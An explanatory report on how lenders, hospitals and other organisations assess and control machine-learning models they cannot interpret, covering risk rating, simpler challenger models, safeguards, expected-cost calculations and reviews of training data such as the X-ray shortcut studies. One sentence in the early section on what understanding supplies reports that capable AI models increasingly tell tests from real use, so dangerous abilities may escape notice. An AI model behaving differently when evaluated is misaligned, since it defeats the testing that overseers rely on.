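# How organisations manage AI models they cannot interpret: risk assessment, data review, inspection, expert judgement and monitoring

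## What is missing when a model cannot be interpreted

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rules from past examples instead of from a programmer. A bank, for instance, gives a learning procedure its records of old loans, including which borrowers repaid. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, until the model's predictions fit the records well. The bank then applies the model to new borrowers. Hospitals, insurers, shops and public offices use models similarly. A person can sometimes read off what a model has learned, but often nobody can, including the people who built it.

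An organisation that relies on a model it cannot interpret still has to decide whether to trust it, in which cases and with what precautions. It decides indirectly, by assessing the risk, studying the data, testing the model from outside, asking experts and monitoring the model in use. How well these methods work depends on what the organisation would otherwise have learned by interpreting the model.

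### Interpretability, explainability and opacity

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes interpretability from explainability, which people often confuse. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability is how well someone can explain its output to a person. If a loan model is interpretable, the lender can trace how an application led to a refusal. If it is only explainable, nobody can follow those steps, but the lender can still give the applicant a reason, for example that a smaller debt would have changed the decision. How much of either quality is enough depends on who is asking and why.

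Other writers use the words differently. Policy documents mostly use "explainability" and academic papers "interpretability", sometimes for the same thing. US regulatory agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses the terms, using explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. The rest of this report uses the definitions of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which suit an organisation that runs a model because it may be able to give its customers reasons without understanding the mechanism. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings its users or builders cannot understand well enough to say why it gives its outputs.

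Models are hard to interpret mostly because of their size and the way their inputs interact. In a linear regression, each input has one weight, and the prediction is a sum that a person could check by hand. A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers, each of which combines the results of the one before and transforms them nonlinearly. The effect of any input therefore depends on the values of the others, and no single parameter corresponds to an input such as income or age. The owner may be able to see every parameter and still be unable to explain the model's output. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings would fit the same data, and the owner cannot tell from a good fit which pattern the model relies on. Language models also draw each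 word at random from the likely candidates, so they can answer the same question differently twice.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so even a model made of plain if-then rules becomes hard to follow as it grows. Sometimes the obstacle is that another company supplied the model. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, half reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, for this reason.

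### What understanding would supply

A model can do well on its training data by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer there for a reason that does not hold in use. An owner who can interpret the model has a chance of seeing the shortcut before it does harm.

Understanding also allows prediction. An engineer who knows the formula for the load on a beam can calculate it for a beam that nobody has built. The owner of an opaque model knows how it behaved on the cases somebody tested and must guess at the rest. Even these tests have become less informative for the most capable general-purpose systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

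When a model goes wrong, someone who understands it can find the faulty part and change it. The owner of an opaque model sees the bad output but cannot find the part that caused it. The owner can retrain the model on different data, but cannot tell by inspecting it whether the fault is gone or has only moved elsewhere.

The people affected by a decision also need reasons for it. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know what to change or contest, and a supervisor wants to check that the refusal was not based on unlawful discrimination. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to an output. They can supply reasons after the fact, but those reasons may not match what the model did.

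### The pneumonia model

A much-cited case of a right answer for a wrong reason comes from hospital records. In the mid-1990s, a project with several partner institutions tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which holds 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died.

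The most accurate models of the 1990s were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused, the neural network led by only about 0.02.

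The project also trained a model made of readable rules, which was less accurate. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to the doctors on the project, who said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals regard them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records therefore didn't show how asthmatics would fare if doctors did not treat them at once, which the project needed to know.

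Measuring accuracy on similar records would not have exposed the problem. The researchers tested their models in the usual way, on patients from the same records whom they had held back from training. The asthmatics among them had received the same prompt care and had mostly survived, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored better than one that rated them high-risk, as the doctors did. The prediction would have become dangerous only when a hospital acted on it and sent asthmatics home. Collecting records that would reveal the error beforehand would have been unethical, because it would have meant withholding care from some of these patients.

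The team inferred, reasonably but without testing it, that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern too, since the rules had learned it from the same data. They knew several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics, but they gave up the network because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could correct that by changing one weight.

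The worry about further patterns was justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on the old data. It gives each input its own curve, which a person can inspect, and adds terms for a few pairs of inputs that act together. The model showed the asthma effect again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, probably for the same reason. The rules of the 1990s had missed these last two patterns. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. But the data was a table of 46 well-defined inputs, so the result gives little guidance for models that work on images or free text.

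Caruana adds that the asthma pattern is not wrong in itself. An insurer should use it to forecast deaths under current care when setting prices and reserves. But the same model is hazardous when a doctor uses it to decide whom to admit, so an organisation cannot judge whether a model is sound until it has specified the model's purpose.

### How practitioners say they cope

Few organisations have a second, readable model and experts to consult. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at start-ups, established companies outside the technology giants, an investment firm and a municipal office. Many were relaxed about black-box models. Several said they learned enough by feeding a model chosen inputs and studying the outputs. One shopping company had tuned its recommendation model to win clicks, then found that it began to show customers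 blurry pictures and odd content. The company responded by testing the model's outputs in the same way, but more strictly.

Other organisations limited what they let a model do. One property firm was willing to automate quality checks but left valuations to people. Another stopped using proprietary models because it found them hard to inspect when problems arose. Interviewees accepted the opacity where they saw little potential for harm. A medical diagnostics start-up considered explanations unnecessary because its product only supported a human's diagnosis, and several others also relied on a person to overrule bad outputs.

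Hopkins and Booth doubt some of this. The diagnostics start-up called its model's blind spots low-risk because a mistake meant a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one, but the patient might not consider that low-risk. People also tend to accept a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone, which makes them less reliable as a final check.

Probing is also limited, because a model can have too many combinations of inputs to test them all. In the pneumonia data, a tester who switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and reran the neural network would probably have seen the predicted risk fall. With 46 inputs, the tester could switch each one in turn. But inputs can also act in combination, and 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs. A second hospital dataset that Caruana and colleagues studied has 3,956 inputs, which make about 7.8 million pairs. At that size the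 tester has to choose what to try, and choosing well takes the kind of medical knowledge that made the asthma rule look odd.

The interviews are also weak evidence that probing works. They record what 17 people said about their own practice before large language models came into wide use, and nobody checked which faults the probing had missed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews a much larger body of evidence, 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the studies from before 2022, staff mostly improvised their attempts to make models understandable. Since 2023 the work has become more formal, with organisations setting explicit goals for explainability, running internal audits, assigning people to the task and adapting tools such as SHAP and LIME to the audience. The relaxed approach reported in 2021 is therefore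 out of date for many companies, though perhaps less so for the kind that Hopkins and Booth visited, since start-ups still struggle to find time and money for such work.

More formal work has not brought secure understanding. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists over-trusted charts from interpretability tools and used them to rationalise suspicious model behaviour, and they find the same mistake in studies from 2023 to 2025. Existing tools also concentrate on model outputs and give little help with earlier stages such as labelling data or choosing inputs. The asthma pattern, for example, was in the records before anyone trained a model. Outside experts might recognise such a pattern, but they are expensive and short of time. Of the 161 studies reviewed, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is a far better guide to what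 practitioners do than to whether their practices work.

### The substitutes, and an invented lender

Organisations try to make up for parts of the missing understanding in several ways. They examine the data to find wrong reasons before a model can learn them. They test the model from outside, observing a sample of its behaviour because they cannot predict it from the model's workings. Explanation tools offer reasons for single outputs, both to the people affected and to staff looking for a fault. Experts judge whether the model's behaviour makes sense, as the doctors did with the asthma rule, and can take responsibility for decisions that cannot be explained from the model's workings. Once the model is in use, staff monitor it for failures that nobody foresaw. Risk assessment does not restore any understanding, but organisations use it to decide how much they can do without, given what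 the model is for.

Suppose a lender uses an opaque model to decide 100,000 loan applications a year, and 2% of the decisions are wrong, either because the borrower fails to repay or because the model refused someone who would have repaid. That is 2,000 wrong decisions a year, or about eight every working day. The overall rate does not show which applicants are most affected. If 1,000 of them were newly self-employed and the model got 400 of those wrong, the error rate among the other 99,000 could be 1.6% and the total would still be 2%. A real lender would not even know the overall rate this precisely. It finds out when a borrower defaults, but an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay, so its records cannot show which refusals were wrong. The hospital's records had a similar gap, because prompt treatment hid the danger of asthma.

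## Risk assessment: deciding whether an opaque model may be used

Before a lender lets an opaque model decide loan applications, an assessor has to judge whether the expected benefit is worth the risk. The assessor states what the model is for, identifies the harms it could do, rates the risk and compares the model with a simpler one. The lender then sets safeguards and accepts or refuses the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

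Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors tightened their demands on models after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. It is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or operates unsafely.

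### Purpose and possible harms

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies recommend starting with a clear statement of purpose, because the choice of data, method and tests depends on it. They warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. A hospital would have misapplied the pneumonia network by using it to decide whom to send home. For the lender, "improve credit decisions" would be too vague a purpose. "Approve or refuse applications for unsecured personal loans of up to £25,000" is specific enough for an auditor to notice if another department starts using the scores to set credit-card limits, which would need its own analysis.

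The assessor identifies possible harms by following each output to the decision it triggers. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses its outputs. When the lender's model approves someone who then defaults, the lender loses money. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the lender loses the interest, and the applicant loses the loan and may have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. An assessor can easily overlook the applicant's loss. The US agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and their examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as errors in its financial statements.

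Some harms come from several models together. If the lender's fraud check and its credit model use the same income data, one error in the data will distort both. The agencies therefore advise banks to assess the combined risk of all their models as well as the risk of each one.

### Inherent risk and materiality

When people call a model risky, they may mean that it is likely to be wrong or that a lot depends on it. The Federal Reserve calls the first inherent risk and the second materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. A bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of a loan portfolio, but it has to judge purpose.

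The lender's model has high inherent risk because it is complex, it uses figures that applicants supply themselves, and the lender's records do not show what would have happened if it had lent to the people it refused. Its materiality is also high, because it decides 100,000 applications a year in the firm's main business. If the firm used the same type of model to choose which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts, the inherent risk would be similar but the materiality would be low. The agencies accept that a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

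The rating determines how thoroughly the bank should validate the model, which means checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. Opacity mostly makes it harder to examine the design, because nobody can read a theory of lending from a neural network's weights. The agencies suggest that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is critical review by independent experts with the standing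 to get a model changed.

An opaque model in an important use will probably get a high risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries, all older than SR 26-2, and found that complexity is one of the factors that raise a model's rating. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority explicitly counts poor explainability as a source of complexity. A high rating brings stricter requirements, many of which depend on somebody being able to explain the model, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, but a sensible rating could hardly avoid it, since an unexplained error does far more damage in a lending model than in a leaflet model.

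### Comparison with a simpler model

The lender could avoid the difficulty by using a model it understands, so it needs to know what it would give up by doing so. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms challenger models, which are often simpler and run on the same cases. The comparison should include scenarios with substantially different inputs.

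Suppose a simple model gets 3% of the lender's 100,000 yearly decisions wrong and the opaque model gets 2% wrong. The opaque model makes 1,000 fewer errors a year, which saves £5 million if an error costs £5,000 on average.

But the opaque model might contain an undetected fault, such as a shortcut that fails when interest rates rise. Suppose the fault would cost £40 million in bad loans, compensation and legal fees. If *p* is the probability that this happens in a given year, the expected yearly loss is *p* × £40 million. This equals the £5 million gain when *p* = 5/40, or 12.5%, which is once every eight years on average. The simple model may have hidden faults too, so *p* should be the extra probability of such a loss from using the opaque model.

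The lender can estimate the £5 million gain only roughly. If the opaque model reduced errors by only half a percentage point, the gain would be £2.5 million and the break-even probability would be 6.25%.

The probability *p* is much harder to estimate, and experience helps little. Even if *p* were 12.5%, the lender would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through three years without trouble (0.875³ ≈ 0.67). A trouble-free run would have to last 23 years before its probability fell below 5%, and by then the lender would have replaced the model many times. Reviewers also cannot look for shortcuts inside an opaque model and judge how likely each one is to fail.

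*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. An organisation faces risk when it does not know what will happen but knows the probabilities, so it can calculate an expected cost. Under epistemic uncertainty, it does not know the probabilities or knows them only partly. The paper defines safety as reducing both where the possible harm is severe. Standard training reduces only the average error on the available examples. Future applicants may differ from past ones, and some kinds of applicant may be so rare in the data that the model's answer depends on assumptions built into the learning method. The lender's *p* is uncertain in this way, so a figure such as 5% or 10% is an assumption. The break-even figure of 12.5% is still useful, because the lender needs only good reason to believe that *p* is well below it.

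### Whether a readable model is less accurate

All of this assumes that the simple model makes more errors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data (tables with meaningful columns such as income or age), where she argues that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks. She concedes that deep learning has major advantages on images, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

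Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that go back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and then reprocessing the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not measure that gain.

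US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if people mistype 1% of the entries, well over half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. She thinks such tools survive partly because a company can charge for predictions from a secret model but not easily for three published rules. She has not met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allows that one may exist.

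Her opponents, who write mostly about medicine, would rather rely on validation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. A plausible theory about breast cancer led surgeons to perform radical mastectomies until clinical trials showed the theory was false. These writers argue that because doctors understand so little about why treatments work, careful testing protects patients better than an explanation does, and that choosing less accurate models because they are interpretable can lead to deaths. They also conclude from the asthma case that hospitals should validate a model for the specific decision it will support rather than insist that it be readable. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that favouring it may be a "lethal prejudice".

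Some critics of explanation tools also assume that opaque models predict better. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who write that the opaque model remains the basis for decisions because it is typically the most accurate. Others still see a use for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor medical systems for flaws and biases.

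Relying on validation makes sense only if someone validates the model. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include external validation (testing a model on data from a different source). The figure covers published research, not products in hospitals, but it weakens any general assurance that testing will make up for opacity. Blackman (2025) reviews the medical arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

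Work published since Rudin's paper mostly supports her claim about tabular data, though much of it is expert opinion. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) reports little evidence that accuracy falls as interpretability rises, although the most accurate model for a given task may still be opaque. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority warning about such a trade-off and a Canadian report expressing doubt that complex models always predict better. They also mention a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training, which is meant to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

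The lender's data is a table, so the lender should not expect an opaque model to be much more accurate than a simple one. If the opaque model makes a third fewer errors, the lender should first check whether its developers put as much effort into the simple model.

### Safeguards

If the lender still prefers the opaque model, it can try to make the hidden fault less likely or less damaging. Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow their categories of safeguard from engineering. The most thorough is to remove the hazard, as airship builders did when they stopped using hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using an interpretable model or dropping inputs that have no causal link to the outcome. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not remove the hazard, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. The lender therefore has to rely mainly on safety margins, ways of failing safely and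 procedures such as audits.

A safety margin can limit how much worse the model performs for one group than for another. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk of harm for protected groups, such as those defined by race or gender, should be at most 5/4 of the risk for others. The lender could extend this limit to newly self-employed applicants. In the earlier example, the model's error rate was 40% for these applicants and 1.6% for everyone else, a ratio of 25 to 1, so it would have failed.

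A model can fail safely by passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Developers usually have it do this when its confidence is low. But Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this confidence means little for kinds of case that were rare or absent in the training data, and they advise always sending rare combinations of inputs to a person.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors allow opaque models only with safeguards. A bank or insurer could use a complex model that falls short of explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. Both the firm and third parties would test frequently whether the model's results are stable and repeatable. The firm would also monitor the outputs and might have to strengthen its data governance and human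 oversight. It could install circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically in extreme situations. Where the potential impact is large, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

The authors are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. They suggest allowing such models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum for the risk weights the models produce.

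Supervisors do not have to adopt this proposal, and parts of it would be hard to apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor would struggle to decide whether a shortfall is limited. Stability tests also miss errors that a model makes consistently. The pneumonia network could have passed them while rating asthmatics as low-risk every time. Human oversight would have been more likely to catch that mistake if the overseers were doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

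A firm can also keep basing its decisions on the simpler model. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The lender could use its simple model for decisions and have staff review the applications for which the opaque model gives a different result. It would gain part of the extra accuracy, and an undetected fault in the opaque model could not by itself cause an applicant to be refused.

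### Accepting or refusing the residual risk

Safeguards can raise the lender's break-even probability. Suppose a circuit breaker and tighter loan limits would reduce the cost of the hidden fault from £40 million to £10 million, and would cost £1 million a year. The yearly gain falls from £5 million to £4 million, but the break-even probability rises from 12.5% to 4/10, or 40%. The lender still doesn't know *p*, but it can be much more confident that *p* is below 40% than that it is below 12.5%. Limiting the damage is often the better investment when nobody can estimate the probability of a fault.

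UK safety regulation has a principle for deciding how far to go. An organisation must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means reducing it until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. Di Francesco and colleagues apply the principle to complex models by treating model risk as an expected cost. For every true situation *s* and every possible output *o*, they multiply the probability of the situation, the probability that the model gives that output in that situation, and the cost of the decision that follows. Then they add up the results:

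R = Σₛ Σₒ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × cost(o, s)

The organisation calculates R for each option, including its existing practice, which also carries some risk, and prefers the option with the lowest R.

Di Francesco and colleagues use the example of a neural network that sorts X-ray images of welds into sound welds and three kinds of defect: cracking, porosity (small cavities) and lack of penetration, where weld metal is missing from the joint. The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. They compare three ways of working. A person can inspect every image at £350 each, the network can decide alone, or a person can check only the images in which the network reports cracking or lack of penetration. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000, while an unrepaired defect can cause a failure that costs far more. They assume that the human inspector never makes a mistake, which sets the hardest standard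 for the network.

They do not take the test results at face value. The network recognised all 60 images that showed lack of penetration, so its measured error rate for that defect was zero. But 60 images cannot prove that it never errs. The authors' statistical method has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each of the four possible answers, which leaves a 1-in-64 chance that the network would pass such a weld as sound. With their assumptions, a failure from this defect costs £97,500 on average, so that small chance alone adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each image. These are the expected costs per image:

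| True state of the weld | Person inspects all | Network decides alone | Person checks serious alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Full human inspection is cheapest when a weld has a defect, and checking only the serious alarms is cheapest when it has none, so the choice depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, checking only the serious alarms becomes cheapest overall once about 84.5% of welds are sound. But it cannot catch the most expensive mistake, because the inspector never sees images that the network has passed as sound. The lender could have the same problem if staff reviewed only the refusals, since they would never see the bad loans that the model had approved.

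Di Francesco and colleagues then calculate how much further testing would be worth. They take the expected cost of the best option on present knowledge and subtract the expected cost if the operator could learn the network's exact reliability before choosing. The difference is £5,107 for 100 images showing lack of penetration, where the options cost nearly the same and new information could change the choice. For sound welds, they do not expect further testing to change the choice, so it is worth nothing. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

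That is a looser rule than ALARP as the paper defines it, since a cost can exceed a benefit without being disproportionate to it. The calculation also depends on future images resembling the 246 in the test. If the network relied on a shortcut that fails with another X-ray machine, the table would not show the fault. The paper recognises part of this problem and calls for reassessment when the data changes, and for a separate study of how the system could fail.

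Ordish and colleagues avoid the need for a probability by scoring the worst harm to which a medical model could contribute. A development team scores the model's opacity from 1 to 4. It scores four other factors on the same scale: how automated the decision is, how often the model retrains, how many relevant inputs are missing and how weak the evidence for its inputs is. The team adds these four scores, multiplies the sum by a score from 1 to 4 for the worst-case harm, and compares the result with the opacity score.

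Suppose a team scored the pneumonia network 2 for automation, 1 for retraining, 3 for missing inputs and 2 for weak evidence. The total of 8 is multiplied by 3 for a possible serious injury, giving 24. If the team had known about the asthma pattern, it would have raised the evidence score to 4 and the result to 30, but the network's opacity made the pattern hard to detect. Ordish and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody can see how much a model relies on each input, the team cannot compare that reliance with the medical evidence. The scores are useful mainly for starting a discussion about controls, a more interpretable model or a different design. Ordish and colleagues consider opacity defensible if the team has enough assurance that the outputs are accurate, or if interpretability would add nothing for the intended use.

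Some supervisors have already decided that certain risks are unacceptable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a third-party model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. US and Japanese guidance instead lets firms adjust their validation work to the information they could get from the supplier.

### The duty under the EU AI Act

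The European Union's AI Act will make risk assessment a legal duty for many opaque models. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It must also test the system, take account of monitoring results and adopt measures that reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. The Act doesn't ban opaque models or set a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

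Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. If the lender built its own model and used it on applicants in the EU, it would be a provider and would have to comply. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

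## Data understanding: examining what the model learned from

The lender cannot tell from its model's parameters why the model refuses an applicant, but it can read the loan records the model learned from. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, points out that data essentially determines how a machine-learning model behaves, as instructions do for ordinary software. An engineer can check ordinary software by reading its code, and the nearest equivalent for an opaque model is to read its training data.

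The data limits what the model could have learned. If the hospital records had contained no sign of asthma, the pneumonia network could not have linked asthma to survival. But records usually contain many patterns that predict the outcome, and a reviewer who found them all still would not know which ones the model uses. The reviewer also has to examine all the data the model learned from. Developers often start with a model that someone else trained on other data, which commercial suppliers may not disclose.

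### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also work at hospitals that supplied no training images. The study used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

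The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on images that the models had not seen. These are the AUC scores:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

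The model trained on both sets scored a high 0.931 on the pooled test, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone.

The pooled score is high because the AUC measures how often a model rates a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Given the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, in about 73% of these pairs the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model that rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% both images come from the same hospital, so the model is right half the time by chance. In the remaining 2% the hospitals are reversed and the model is wrong. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, they got 0.861.

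The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it recognised 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the token was not essential. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

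Using a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network identified whether images from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

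A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have relied on it, so Zech and colleagues tested this with five datasets. Each had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The researchers varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, so this is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

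The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The table gives a score of 0.815, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.745 and 0.885. The 0.815 is also the highest of the three Indiana scores, so pooling the data may have helped even though it created a shortcut.

### What later studies of X-ray models found

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. They rebuilt such a dataset with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 other images from the NIH. The models they trained on it lost half of their predictive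 performance on images from Spain.

Models trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region also did well on familiar data and badly elsewhere. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the models' predictions changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. For example, a model that recognises a patient's sex could use a difference in infection rates between men and women wherever that difference exists.

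More recent models have shortcuts of another kind. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to disease-free X-rays. All the models they tested then changed their predictions for the other diseases. In the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the ranking of every tested condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of the increase may be legitimate, since radiologists found that the generator often made an unintended change, enlarging the heart. But when the researchers added edited images to a model's training data, its AUC at outside hospitals improved by 1–11% for five of six conditions.

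Sicker patients often have several of these diseases at once, so a model can use signs of one to predict another. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes in the data would miss this, because every record could be correct.

### Carrying out the review

*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the software company Immuta and the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, says that once staff have clear roles, understanding the data is the most important part of managing a model's risk. It suggests rating data red, amber or green for qualities such as completeness, accuracy and timeliness, then having legal staff and data scientists from outside the project review the ratings. The guide gives no evidence of how many faults such a review finds, and Immuta sells data-management software.

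A reviewer can begin with provenance, the record of where the data came from, who collected and labelled it, and how it was changed. In the lender's data, applicants supply their income, a credit agency supplies their debts, and the lender's accounts show who repaid. The reviewer should then compare outcomes across sources. For the X-ray data, a table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have revealed the danger before anyone trained a model.

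The reviewer next asks which cases are missing. The lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, and it may also have lost cases through routine data cleaning. Suppose its staff delete every application without a full year's income figures, which removes 5,000 of 100,000 applications. If 600 of those came from the 1,000 newly self-employed applicants, the lender has deleted only 5% of all applications but 60% of those from a group for which it already had little data.

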